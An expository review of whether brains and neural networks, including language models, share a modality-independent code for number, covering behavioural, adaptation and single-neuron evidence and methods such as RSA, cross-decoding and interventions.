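# Number representations across modalities as a test of shared abstractions

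## What it would mean for number to be represented independently of modality

Three dots on a screen, three beeps, the numeral "3" and the word "three" have almost nothing physical in common, yet a person can report the same number from any of them. Some animals can match sets of items by number, and artificial neural networks can too, with varying success. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the brain converts every kind of input into a common code for quantity or keeps several codes, each tied to one kind of input, and connects them when a task requires it. AI researchers now ask the same question about the internal states of their models.

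The best-known theory of a common code is the triple-code model of the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. In this model, digits, number words and approximate quantities each have their own code, and the brain rapidly and automatically translates digits and words into the code for quantity. Under the rival encoding complex hypothesis, digits and words have separate systems that interact as the task demands, without translation into a common code. Anceresi, Zdanowski and colleagues (2026) describe both theories in *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations* and report that the field has reached no consensus.

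*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) treats a representation as an internal state that stands in for something, either in the surroundings or abstract. In the strictest sense, then, a single representation of three would be one pattern of activity that occurs in response to three of anything or a symbol for three, and that later stages of processing use in the same way each time. *A generalized sense of number* (Arrighi, Togoli and Burr, 2014) sets a somewhat lower bar, that a truly abstract sense of number should cover any set of separate elements, perceived through any sense and however displayed. That includes the dots and the beeps but not the numeral and the word, whose connection with quantity a person has to learn.

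### Modality, format and presentation mode

Inputs that express the same number can differ in several respects at once. Modality is the channel through which the number arrives: sight, hearing or touch for an animal, and text, image or audio for a model. Format is whether the number is given as a set of items, a numeral (a written digit string such as 52) or a number word. For sets, presentation mode is whether the items appear all at once, like dots on a page, or one after another, like the strokes of a clock. Researchers call the number of items in a set its numerosity, to distinguish it from any symbol for that number.

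| Input | Modality | Format | Presentation mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dots shown together | sight | set of items | all at once |
| Three flashes in a row | sight | set of items | one after another |
| Three beeps | hearing | set of items | one after another |
| "Three", spoken | hearing | number word | does not apply |
| "3", typed into a model | text | numeral | does not apply |
| Photograph of the numeral 3 | image | numeral | does not apply |
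| Photograph of three apples | image | set of items | all at once |

Three dots and three beeps, the usual pair of examples, differ in both modality and presentation mode, since the dots appear together and the beeps come one after another. If a brain area responds differently to them, either difference could be the reason. Comparing flashes with beeps would be cleaner because both can be presented one at a time.

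Replacing a typed "3" with the photograph of the numeral changes the modality but not the format, because the picture still shows a symbol rather than a set of three things. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, similarly gave a model sums such as 17 + 35 both as typed text and as an image of the same characters. The answer is 52 in both cases, but neither input contains 52 objects. An experiment like this can test whether the code for a calculated result stays the same when the modality changes, but not whether the model would represent 52 dots with that same code.

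Authors use these words differently, which makes their claims hard to compare. Arrighi and colleagues use "format" for what the table lists as presentation mode, while Anceresi and colleagues use "notation" for the difference between digits and words. *Tactile to visual number priming in the left intraparietal cortex*, a study of sighted people who read Braille, makes the same three-way division as the table but uses the names notation, presentation format and sensory modality. A claim that some code is "format-independent" may therefore concern dots and flashes, or it may concern dots and digits, which differ much more from each other.

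### Distance, ratio and the features that vary with number

People are slower and less accurate at saying which of two digits is larger when the digits are close, such as 8 and 9, than when they are far apart, such as 2 and 9. This is the distance effect, and it also holds for sets of items. Monkeys that have to match a display of dots by number make most of their mistakes with neighbouring numbers.

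Size matters too, because two dots are easier to tell from three than twelve from thirteen. Weber's law covers both facts. It states that the smallest difference an observer can notice, ΔI, is a constant fraction of the quantity I it starts from:

ΔI / I = c

If c were 0.2, an observer who could just tell 12 dots from 10 would need 24 to tell them from 20, and 60 to tell them from 50. Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, reports a fraction of 0.55 for adults who saw 4 to 30 dots too briefly to count them. Starting from 10 dots, they would need about 15 or 16 to notice the difference half the time. A logarithmic inner scale produces this constant ratio because it turns equal ratios into equal steps, so log 12 − log 10 equals log 60 − log 50. The fit is approximate, and Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates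 of numerosity really adhere to Weber’s law?*, reanalyzed two much-cited data sets to test how good it is.

Weber's law holds for things seen, heard and felt, so *Quantum spin models for numerosity perception* treats it as the mark of a central mechanism that receives input from all the senses. This inference is weak, because three separate logarithmic scales, one for each sense, would produce the same behaviour. With symbols, the effects may not need a scale of quantity at all. Anceresi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned new, arbitrary symbols for 1 to 3 and 7 to 9, but none for 4 to 6. They then compared the symbols for 3 and 7 as quickly and accurately as if the two numbers were neighbours. Associations between symbols, learned in the order the symbols appeared, seem to have produced that distance effect.

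According to *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific*, Cohen Kadosh and Walsh raised a more general objection, that most of the evidence for an abstract code consists of null results. Researchers looked for a difference between two kinds of input and found none, but a test that is too coarse would miss a real difference.

A response that appears to depend on number may actually depend on something else. If every dot has the same size, doubling the number of dots doubles the total area they cover and, within a fixed frame, their density. Features like these, which vary with number and could explain the response, are called non-numerical confounds. Shrinking the dots as their number increases can hold total area constant, but then dot size varies with number. Nieder points out that no single display can remove every confound. Experimenters therefore control one confound in some displays and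 another in the rest, without telling the subject, and look for a response that stays the same across all of them.

In sequences, number is also confounded with time. Adding beeps makes a sequence longer if the rate is fixed, or faster if the duration is fixed. Arrighi and colleagues fitted every test sequence into two seconds, so ten events came at twice the rate of five. Some confounds are shared across the senses. A brain that registered only the total amount of light or sound would rank one to four dots and one to four beeps in the same order without any grasp of number. Symbols are confounded with other things, such as how often each one occurs. One theory of how people compare digits attributes their better performance with small numbers to frequency alone.

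### How a brain or a network carries a number

Some nerve cells, called number neurons, fire most for one particular number of items. One might fire most at four dots, less at three or five, and hardly at all at one or ten. The plot of its firing against the number shown is its tuning curve. According to Nieder, these curves get wider as the preferred number goes up and become symmetric on a logarithmic axis, which matches behaviour. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found other cells in monkeys that had no preferred number and whose firing changed steadily with number from 2 to 32.

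An artificial neural network consists of units, which are very simplified versions of neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on a single number. Like neurons, units can have tuning curves. In the small network in *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense*, an output unit responds most to its preferred numerosity and less to numbers further away.

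A language model first splits its input text into tokens (words, parts of words or digits) and replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector called its embedding. Training tends to give similar embeddings to tokens that occur in similar contexts. Anceresi and colleagues took 300-number embeddings from a simple model that had learned from about 11 billion words of Italian, without explicit training on quantity. The distance between the embeddings of two digits correlated at 0.86 with the numerical difference between them. For number words, the correlation was 0.85.

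In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the embedding is the initial value of a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own contribution. In Gemma4-12B-it, the model that Juan and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 3,840 components and passes through 48 layers. Text and images both enter it, so we can ask whether the model represents a number along the same direction in this vector space for both.

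*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) lays out a description that applies to both brains and networks. Each neuron or unit is one axis of a space, and its activity is a position on that axis. The activity of the whole population at one moment is then a point, and the numbers from one to nine become nine points in some arrangement.

### Four findings and the tests for them

The weakest finding is that number is readable within each modality. A researcher records activity while a subject sees dots, trains a probe (a simple classifier or regression) to predict the number from that activity, and tests it on new trials. The researcher then does the same with beeps. Success shows that the activity contains the number in a form that a simple probe can extract. The probe must be simple because a complex one could itself do much of the processing needed to extract the number.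 Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of every object in view, but in a form that needs much further processing before a simple probe can extract it. Separate probes for dots and beeps don't show how the two codes are related.

Two codes share a geometry when they keep the same relative distances between numbers, for instance when three lies nearer to four than to nine in both. The usual test is representational similarity analysis (RSA). The researcher computes the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of numbers, first for dots and then for beeps, and correlates the two lists of distances. Kriegeskorte and Kievit stress that this is convenient because RSA compares only distances, so researchers don't need to know which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, or to which unit in a network.

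However, RSA ignores direction. Juan and colleagues note that it gives the same score to two codes that coincide and to two codes that differ by a rotation. Two codes have shared coordinates when they use the same directions, units or neurons for the same numbers. Cross-decoding tests for this by training a probe on dots and testing it on beeps. Success is much more informative than a high RSA score, but it can also result from a confound common to both modalities or from the response. If a subject is about to say "three" in both cases, or a model is about to print the digit 3, the probe may be decoding the upcoming answer.

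Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, give an example of representations that share a geometry but not coordinates. They compared the vectors that language models form for the numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks, such as stating a quantity or naming the next number. In one model, the directions that mattered in one task typically accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in another. Yet the vectors from different tasks matched closely after a suitable linear transformation, with correlations mostly between 0.80 and 0.90.

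None of these three findings shows whether the system uses the code. The fourth is that the codes play the same causal role in producing behaviour, which a researcher can show only by intervening. In an interchange intervention on a model, the researcher replaces part of the internal state for three with the corresponding part from an input of five and checks whether the answer changes to five. Baker and colleagues also distinguish how usable information is, which probes and RSA measure, from whether the system actually uses it, which is a causal question.

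A model may make little use of information that can be detected in its internal state. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes to predict from one language model's internal state whether it would answer a problem correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66 percent of the time, but removing the directions they relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of answers. This example is fairly weak, because always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9 percent, so there was little shared information to use. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) gives a stronger example involving numbers, at boundaries such as the step from one digit to two. Changing the model's state in early layers moved its confidence by as much as 0.62. In later layers, where RSA showed the clearest structure, the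 same kind of change moved it by at most 0.06.

### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose a system has only two neurons, so each internal state is a point on a plane. Dots drive the first neuron and beeps drive the second. n dots put the system at (n, 0), and n beeps put it at (0, n).

To apply RSA, we list the distances between the numbers 1 to 4 for dots and for beeps. In both lists, the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4 have distances 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1, so the correlation between the lists is 1.

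A probe trained on the dots returns the first coordinate as the number. Putting weight on the second coordinate wouldn't improve the fit, so standard fitting methods set that weight to zero. Every beep has a first coordinate of 0, so the probe returns zero for one beep and zero for four. The beeps have the same geometry as the dots but different coordinates. Rotating the beeps a quarter turn clockwise carries (0, n) to (n, 0), and the same probe then gets every beep right.

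Whether the two codes serve the same function depends on how a later stage uses them. Suppose that stage adds the two coordinates, so it gets 3 from both (3, 0) and (0, 3). If an experimenter adds one unit along the dot axis while three beeps play, the state moves to (1, 3) and the answer changes to four, so changing the dot coordinate alters a judgement about sounds. Suppose instead that the system has a separate reader for each axis and uses only the second for sounds. The same edit then leaves the answer unchanged. RSA and cross-decoding give identical results for the two systems, but the intervention distinguishes them.

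The perfect correlation in this example is also much weaker evidence than it looks. If the labels on the four beep patterns are shuffled at random, two of the 24 possible orders give a perfect match, the correct one and its exact reverse, so a perfect score arises by chance one time in twelve. That misses the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, put the minimum for this kind of shuffling test at seven stimuli, and their software requires twenty. RSA would also give a perfect score to a code that reversed the order, with one beep where four belongs. A logarithmic scale would distinguish the two orders, because its gaps shrink as the numbers grow.

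Adding more stimuli solves the statistical problem but leaves a deeper one, which is that codes that keep numbers in order resemble one another whatever they encode. If the numbers 1 to 4 are spaced evenly for dots and logarithmically for beeps, the two lists of distances still correlate at 0.90. No arrangement of four numbers in order along a line can correlate with the even one at less than about 0.45, and the lowest correlation comes from a code that separates one from the rest and treats two, three and four as identical. Codes for total area and total duration would beat shuffled labels just as easily, so a more useful test compares number with rival orderings such as area, duration or loudness. Nili and colleagues make the general point that many models will explain some part of any data set, so a researcher learns little without comparing several of them.

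Aligning the patterns by rotation needs a similar check. In a recording from hundreds of neurons, an unrestricted linear map can carry almost any four patterns onto any other four, so a good fit to the numbers used for fitting is uninformative. Juan and colleagues allowed only a rotation and one overall change of scale, and tested the resulting map on sums left out of the fit.

### Number as a test of shared abstractions

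These distinctions relate to a much broader claim, which Huh and colleagues named the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different data, by different methods and in different modalities converge on one shared statistical model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which the networks converge only on a model of whatever structure generates their observations. Even the modest version combines several claims. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that different systems share some structure from the claims that the shared part is growing and that it is accurate.

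Number suits this question unusually well because the correct relations between numbers are known. Four is one more than three, and six is twice three, in any system that represents them, whereas nobody can say exactly how far apart "cat" and "justice" should be. Researchers can therefore check whether representations are accurate as well as whether they agree. They can also hold number fixed while varying size, spacing, duration, loudness or notation, which lets them test rival explanations more easily than they usually can for richer concepts.

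Researchers can give the same test to very different learners. Nieder compared people, macaques and carrion crows on a task in which the subject sees a display of dots, waits, and then picks another display with the same number. For 4 to 30 dots, twenty adults and two monkeys had the same Weber fraction, 0.55. Two crows had a Weber fraction of 1.42, perhaps partly because they had faced wider gaps between the numbers and had less need to be exact. An experimenter can show the same displays to an image network, record the activity of its units, and look for the same curves.

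## Behavioural experiments on matching number across the senses

The simplest test of whether the senses share a number code is to ask people to compare a set they see with a set they hear. If the brain keeps separate codes for sights and sounds, comparing across the senses should be harder than comparing within one. *The construction of large number representations in adults* (Barth, Kanwisher and Spelke, 2003) tested this prediction in four experiments with 11 to 15 adults each.

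In Barth and colleagues' first experiment, people were given two sequences of flashes, two of tones, or one of each, and judged whether the numbers were the same. Each sequence had 10, 20 or 30 items, presented at six to eleven per second, faster than most people can count. Later experiments added arrays of dots shown all at once, and the last one asked whether the second set had more or fewer items than the first. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Barth and colleagues compared each person's accuracy in the mixed condition with their accuracy in whichever unmixed condition they found harder, since the harder one limits how well they can do in the mixed condition.

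| What people compared | Harder single condition | Mixed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Flashes with tones (same or different) | 73% | 73% |
| Flashes with dots (same or different) | 71% | 70% |
| Dots with tones (same or different) | 77% | 70% |
| Dots with tones (more or fewer) | 81% | 77% |

Only the drop from 77 to 70 percent was statistically significant. The drop from 81 to 77 percent just missed the threshold, but it came from the most careful experiment. Each person's worse score is partly due to chance, so picking it after the fact makes the single-condition figure too low and hides some of the drop. In the last experiment, Barth and colleagues therefore used one session to find the harder condition and two later sessions to score it. Their follow-up studies also always showed a slight deficit. Accuracy probably does fall slightly when modality and presentation mode both change.

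Duration may have helped people in the experiment with flashes and tones. Barth and colleagues varied the rate of the tones to prevent this, but at the rates they give, 10 tones last at most about 1.4 seconds and 20 tones at least about 1.7, so people could have told them apart by duration alone. The paper also mentions sequence lengths that don't fit these rates, so the real overlap is unclear. The comparison of dots with tones is better evidence because an array of dots has no duration that corresponds to its number, even though this is the experiment in which people did worse across the senses than within one.

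If one code served both senses, people who are precise with dots should also tend to be precise with tones. *Get in touch with numbers*, a study of number comparison by touch, describes earlier work in which adults' performance with dot arrays hardly correlated with their performance with tone sequences. Performance with flashes and with tones did correlate, so the split seems to be between simultaneous and sequential presentation more than between senses. These results don't rule out a shared code, because one with two separate, noisy inputs could produce the same pattern.

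### Monkeys, rats and newborns

Adults might turn both sets into a verbal estimate such as "about twenty", which animals cannot do. In *Monkeys match the number of voices they hear* (2005), Kerry Jordan, Elizabeth Brannon and their colleagues played untrained rhesus monkeys the "coo" calls of two or three unfamiliar monkeys and showed them videos of two or three animals. Most of the monkeys tested preferred the video that matched the number of voices. According to Scientific American's *Monkey Hear, Monkey Count*, each monkey took the test once, without a reward, so it had no chance to learn the match during the experiment.

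However, voices and faces usually occur together in ordinary life. Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, point out that a listener who hears three voices may imagine three faces and then look for them. The listener would need to keep track of three individuals but would not need a general code for number.

Jordan, Maclean and Brannon (2008), in *Monkeys match and tally quantities across senses*, avoided this problem by using larger numbers and arbitrary shapes and sounds. They trained two monkeys to choose an array of one to nine squares that matched the number of items in a sequence. The monkeys were as accurate when the sequence consisted of sounds as when it consisted of shapes, and they succeeded with numbers not used in training. When a sequence mixed shapes and sounds, they could choose the array that showed the total.

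Rats can add across the senses too. In a 1984 experiment that Barth and colleagues describe, Church and Meck taught rats to press one lever after two lights or two bursts of noise, and another lever after four. When two lights and two sounds came together, the rats pressed the lever for four, although they had learned to press the other lever for two lights or two sounds alone. Izard and colleagues object that training itself may create such links, either by connecting two separate codes or, with only two levers, by teaching the animal "less" and "more".

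Izard and colleagues tested number matching in newborns, who have neither words nor training. The 48 babies, on average two days old, heard groups of repeated syllables for two minutes and then saw pictures of coloured shapes, some with as many shapes as there were syllables in a group and some with a different number. When the numbers were 4 and 12, 15 of 16 babies looked longer at the matching pictures. The result was the same for 6 and 18, but for 4 and 8 only 11 of 16 looked longer at the matching pictures, which was not significant. The team excluded another 50 babies, mostly because they fussed or fell asleep.

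In earlier experiments, some older babies looked longer at the matching set, some looked longer at the other one, and some showed no preference. Izard and colleagues suggest that number stands out more for newborns because they perceive fewer of the details that distinguish particular sights and sounds. That could explain why an ability present at birth is hard to detect a few months later, but it also means that failures in older babies are only weak evidence against the theory.

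In *Neural evidence for an abstract sense of number in humans at birth* (2026), Marco Buiatti of the University of Trento and his colleagues looked for the match in brain activity. They used caps of sensors to record electrical activity (EEG) in the brains of 21 newborns. According to Lrytas' *Daug kas nustebs* (2026), a Lithuanian press report, the babies heard 90 seconds of syllables in groups of 4 or 12 and saw 4 or 12 dots for up to 50 seconds. The researchers repeated each picture at a fixed rate and used the EEG to measure how strongly the brain followed that rate, a method called frequency tagging. The response was significantly smaller when the number of dots matched the number of syllables.

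Brains usually respond less to repeated stimuli, so the team concluded that the newborn brain treats four dots after four syllables as a repetition. *Neural Dynamics of Cross-Modal Numerosity Integration in Human Newborns*, an earlier conference abstract by Buiatti, Eccher and colleagues (2025), emphasized that the response to sounds grew while the response to dots shrank in central regions, and proposed that the babies were processing both streams jointly. On that account, the smaller response to dots might partly reflect a shift towards the sounds. Either way, the brain must have registered some correspondence, but telling "few" from "many" would have been enough, because the only numbers were 4 and 12. The sample is also small. *Newborn infants show neural sensitivity to changes in auditorily presented numerical information*, an EEG study of hearing alone, included 104 babies and criticized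 the low statistical power of earlier work.

### Number or amount

The subjects in these experiments may have matched amounts rather than numbers. Leibovich and colleagues argued in 2017 that people start with a sense of continuous magnitudes, such as area, density and duration, and only later learn to separate number from them. Their best argument is that controlling for different confounds in different displays shows only that no single feature explains all the answers. A subject could still use area in one display and density in the next, or a weighted mixture of both.

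Perhaps the best evidence in Clarke and Beck's 2021 defence of the number sense is an illusion in which thin lines join some of the dots into pairs. The lines change what counts as one item, so people see fewer items, although the total area and brightness hardly change. Clarke and Beck also appeal to matching across the senses, since tones have neither area nor density. *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, which is mostly about how animals can pass number tests without using number, counts transfer across the senses among the strongest evidence for the same reason.

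But a baby could pair more of one thing with more of another, as with total light and total sound. *The association of brightness with number/duration in human newborns* (Bonn, Netskou and colleagues, 2019) reports that newborns associate changes in number, length and duration. The 48 babies in the paper's own study looked longer, on average, when an object's brightness changed along with the number and duration of sounds.

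The controls in the 2009 newborn study don't exclude this kind of pairing. Izard and colleagues made the groups of syllables last the same time, so 12 syllables came faster than 4. They also kept the size and density of the shapes the same, so 12 shapes covered more of the screen than 4. A baby who matched faster sounds with a larger coloured area would have looked at the picture with the matching number.

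The case that adults judge number itself is stronger. Barth and colleagues suggest that the brain works out number from area and density, much as it works out depth from texture and the difference between the two eyes' images. Area would then bias people's judgements of number even though they are judging number. This account fits the joined-dots illusion and the many experiments in which size or spacing distorts estimates.

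### Two codes and a translation

Even if people match by number, they could use separate codes for dots and beeps and translate between them only when they have to compare. Anobile, Arrighi and colleagues (2016) raise this problem in *A shared numerical representation for action and perception*. People make the match when they decide on an answer, so the visual and auditory information could be combined at any stage up to that decision. In the two-neuron example, such a system would have separate axes for dots and beeps and rotate one onto the other just before answering.

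Translation should add errors, which is why the small costs in the adult experiments seem to favour a common code. But independent sources of noise combine by their squares:

σ_total = √(σ_comparison² + σ_translation²)

If translation is 30 percent as noisy as the comparison, total noise rises by only about 4 percent. In a simple model with normally distributed noise, accuracy would fall from 81 percent to about 80 percent, a difference far too small to detect with eleven people. The drop to 77 percent that Barth and colleagues observed would correspond to translation about 60 percent as noisy as the comparison. Their results are therefore compatible with either a common code or quite good translation.

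Some of their subjects may not have needed a number code, because they compared dots with tones by pairing them one by one. One person described "imagining shooting a bullet at a dot each time I heard a tone". The newborn results make translation through words or training implausible, but an inborn connection could still link two separate codes.

### Adaptation between senses

Adaptation avoids this problem because participants don't have to compare numbers across senses. After someone looks at a large number of dots for a few seconds, a later set in the same place seems to contain fewer dots than it does, and after a small number it seems to contain more. If exposure to tones changes how many flashes a person sees, the two senses must interact somewhere, even though the person only judges the flashes.

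Arrighi and colleagues exposed people to irregular sequences averaging two or eight items per second, for 40 seconds at first and then for 6 seconds before each trial. The participants then estimated the number of items in a new set. When both the sequence and the new set were flashes, estimates fell by 16 percent after the fast sequence and rose by 24 percent after the slow one. The table shows the difference between estimates after slow and fast sequences, as a percentage of the true number.

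| Adapted to | Tested with | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flashes | Flashes | 40% |
| Tones | Tones | 33% |
| Tones | Flashes | 34% |
| Flashes | Tones | 28% |
| Flashes | Dots shown together | 31% |
| Dots shown together | Flashes | 10% |

The transfer from tones to flashes was as strong as adaptation within hearing. That result alone could reflect tempo, because a fast series of tones might make any later series seem slow. Dots shown together have no tempo, so the transfer from flashes to dots is harder to explain by tempo. The reverse transfer, from dots to flashes, was much weaker, and other arrangements Arrighi and colleagues tried gave no significant effect. With a single common code, we would expect transfer in both directions. They could not tell whether the asymmetry was real or they had failed to find the right conditions.

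Anobile and colleagues extended the method to action. People in a dark room, wearing soundproof headphones, tapped in the air behind a screen for six seconds, either slowly or as fast as they could. They then estimated the number of flashes or dots on the screen. On the side where they had tapped, estimates after slow and fast tapping differed by about 20 percent for flashes and 25 percent for dots, compared with 4 and 2 percent on the other side. When people tapped on the left with the right hand, the effect moved to the left side of the screen.

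This dependence on location is evidence against a deliberate strategy or a general habit of answering "few" after fast tapping, because either should affect both sides equally. It is also slightly odd if the sense of number is abstract, since three is the same number on the left and on the right. Anobile and colleagues reply that combining sight with sound or touch also depends on location. When six subjects instead chose the larger of two sets, the gap was smaller, about 15 percent, and only the effect of slow tapping was significant on its own. The experiments on tones and flashes had a total of eight subjects.

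### Whether number adaptation exists

In six experiments with 56 people, Caponi, Castaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-selective adaptation of numerosity perception*, found that adaptation was weaker when the later items differed from the earlier ones in colour, luminance or shape, but not when the first dots moved and the later ones stood still. They concluded that the mechanism works on categories of items as well as on the total. This is in tension with the transfer of adaptation between senses, because if changing dots from blue to green weakens adaptation, changing from tones to flashes might be expected to weaken it much more.

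In *Number adaptation*, Yousif, Clarke and Brannon (2024) doubt that people adapt to number at all. On their "old news" hypothesis, the visual system gives less weight to items that resemble what it has just registered in the same place. A dense display would then make individual dots in later displays less noticeable, and people would report fewer of them even if no number code had changed. Clarke and Brannon are not opponents of the number sense. Clarke defended it with Beck, and Brannon worked on the monkey experiments.

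The old news hypothesis explains the effect of colour, because a green dot after a blue one is new. It explains less well why estimates rise after a sparse display, since filtering out old items should only lower the count. That reverse effect is weaker, and the original report of it rested on two observers, so it could have been a bias in how people answer. In *Adaptation acts directly on the sensory representation of numerosity*, Benedetto, Anobile and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured confidence and reaction times. People should be slowest and least confident when the two sets look equal to them if adaptation changes perception, but when the sets are truly equal if it only biases their answers. They concluded that adaptation changes perception.

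In a reply also titled *Number adaptation*, Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2024) accept that old news may have statistically detectable effects but calculate that these are far too small to explain adaptation. *Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity* (2025) gives the critics more support. One of its two new experiments confirmed their prediction about "neutral" adaptation, where the first display is no more numerous than the later one. But it argues that a filter for specific dots is too narrow an explanation, because adaptation builds up over successive displays. The experiments by Caponi and colleagues suggest the same, because moving dots still produced strong adaptation.

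The transfer from tones to flashes and from taps to dots is the hardest result to explain with the old news hypothesis, because a tone does not make a flash at some position on the screen old news. The experiments that found this transfer also had the smallest samples, so a large replication would be especially valuable. Even a successful replication would not show whether the tones change a code that both senses use or change a separate visual code through a connection to it, because people would give the same answers in both cases.

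## Recordings from single neurons in animals and people

Behaviour cannot settle whether the senses share one code for number or have separate but connected codes, but recordings from the brain may. If they share a code in the strictest sense, some of the neurons that fire for three flashes should also fire for three tones. Researchers can look for such neurons with electrodes fine enough to record from one neuron at a time.

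In a review, Nieder (2012) dates this work to 2002, when two laboratories reported number neurons in monkeys. One found cells that responded to the number of things a monkey saw, and the other found cells that responded to the number of movements it made. For the next ten years, researchers tested each cell in only one modality.

### Cells that respond to sounds and dots

Nieder (2012) made the first direct comparison in *Supramodal numerosity selectivity of neurons in primate prefrontal and posterior parietal cortices*. On each trial, a monkey either saw one to four dots appear one at a time or heard one to four bursts of noise. After a 1.2-second delay, it saw an array of dots and had to release a lever if the array had the same number of items as the sequence. The two monkeys were right on 88 and 92 percent of trials, against 50 percent for guessing, and did about equally well with sounds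 and dots.

To separate number from duration and rate, Nieder mixed three timing schemes at random:

| Length of the sequence | Rhythm | Length of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2.45 seconds | Irregular | Shorter as the number rises |
| Always 2.45 seconds | Regular | Shorter as the number rises |
| Longer as the number rises | Regular | Always 0.35 seconds |

A cell that responded to duration, rhythm or total amount of sound should behave differently under different schemes, but very few of the cells whose responses varied with number did.

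Nieder recorded from 232 cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, and 200 in the ventral intraparietal area, in a groove of the parietal cortex further back. In prefrontal cortex, 42 cells were tuned to the number of sounds, 67 to the number of dots and 25 to both. If the two kinds of tuning were unrelated, only about 12 cells would be expected to have both (42 × 67 / 232). The numbers these 25 cells preferred for sounds and for dots correlated at 0.49, so they clearly tended to agree, but there were many mismatches.

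The parietal evidence is much more limited. Twenty cells were tuned to the number of sounds, 22 to the number of dots and only six to both. In those six cells, the preferred numbers for sounds and dots correlated at 0.92, but only the cells that preferred "one" had exactly the same preference for both.

A preference for "one" is also the easiest to explain without number. Nieder measured a cell's firing after each item while the sequence was playing, and treated the response to the second item as the response to two. A cell that fires when any sequence begins, and less as the sequence goes on, would therefore count as tuned to one, and none of the timing schemes would distinguish it from a cell that responds to number. Cells that fire most at the second or third item, and less before and after it, are much harder to explain without number. Some cells in prefrontal cortex did this for both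 sounds and dots.

Of the 30 prefrontal cells tuned to number during the delay, 18 also fired at different overall rates after sounds and after dots, as did seven of the 20 in parietal cortex. The delay is when we might most expect a code that ignores modality, because the monkey had to remember only the number, not whether it had heard or seen it.

This doesn't rule out a shared code. One of the prefrontal cells fired most for four in both modalities, and its two tuning curves had the same shape, but it fired at a higher rate in one modality. A population of such cells carries both number and modality, and a probe could read the number by ignoring the directions in which activity varies with modality. Training a decoder on sounds and testing it on dots would check this better than counting cells. The statistical test used to count cells in the delay period was also somewhat lenient. It averaged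 over the two modalities, so a cell with strong tuning after dots and none after sounds could pass.

How items are presented seems to matter only at an early stage. In an earlier experiment by Nieder, Diester and Tudusciuc (2006), different parietal cells responded while monkeys viewed dots all at once and while they viewed them one by one. Once the monkey had seen the complete set, a further group of cells represented its number in both cases. This fits the difference in people's precision between simultaneous and sequential presentation. It also suggests that the dispute over whether there is one number code or several may be partly about timing, with separate codes while the items arrive and a common one afterwards.

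### Whether training created the overlap

The monkeys spent months learning this task, and the training may have produced cells that respond to both modalities. Nieder argues that simple learning cannot explain these cells, because the animals never had to match a sequence of sounds to a sequence of dots.

The training weakens this reply because it paired sounds with dots directly. The monkeys first learned to judge sequences of dots. Then, on half of the trials, a burst of noise accompanied every dot, and over several weeks Nieder faded out the dots on those trials until only the noise remained. A cell that already fired for the second dot could have become linked to the second sound through this repeated pairing. In the finished task, sequences of dots and sequences of sounds were both followed by a test array of dots. A monkey that had heard three sounds could prepare to see three dots,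 so some cells that seem to respond to number in any modality may be visual cells that respond to an expected picture.

Viswanathan and Nieder (2013), in *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"*, recorded from monkeys with no training on number. They found cells tuned to the number of dots in both the parietal and prefrontal areas, and the parietal cells responded to number earlier. Tuning to number therefore doesn't require training, at least in vision. But the study didn't include sounds, so it couldn't show whether one cell would respond to both without training. Testing that would require presenting dots and sounds to monkeys that had never learned to match them.

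Behavioural evidence gives some reason to expect a link even without training, since untrained monkeys and newborns seem to match the number of things they see to the number they hear. A shared code that comes from learning is also just as interesting as an inborn one if the question is whether different learners arrive at common codes. The problem is that this particular training practically taught the monkeys to connect what they saw with what they heard.

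### Dots and numerals

Diester and Nieder (2007) used such training deliberately, teaching monkeys to associate the shapes of numerals with numbers of dots, so that 3, for example, stood for three dots. Nieder (2017) writes in *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* that prefrontal cells then responded equally well to a number shown as dots or as a shape. He suggests that number neurons make symbols easier to learn. If some cells already fire for three, the learner only has to attach an arbitrary shape to them.

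People also learn numerals partly by associating them with quantities, so we might expect similar cells in the human brain. In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) looked for them in nine neurosurgical patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus. The patients did sums with the numbers 1 to 5, shown as dots on half of the trials and as numerals on the other half.

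While the patients saw and remembered the first number, 92 of 585 cells (16 percent) were tuned to dots and 16 (3 percent) were tuned to numerals. Six were tuned to both, and four of these had the same preferred number in each format. Kutter and colleagues concluded that two largely separate groups of cells encode number in the two formats.

A dot cell's firing fell gradually as the number moved away from its preferred one, while a numeral cell's firing dropped sharply at the first step and then hardly changed. Decoders trained and tested within a single format identified the right number 65.6 percent of the time for dots and 38.8 percent for numerals, where chance was 20 percent. The dot decoder mostly confused neighbouring numbers, while the numeral decoder was almost as likely to choose a distant number as a near one. So the two formats differ in geometry as well as in which cells respond,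 with numerals represented at nearly equal distances from one another.

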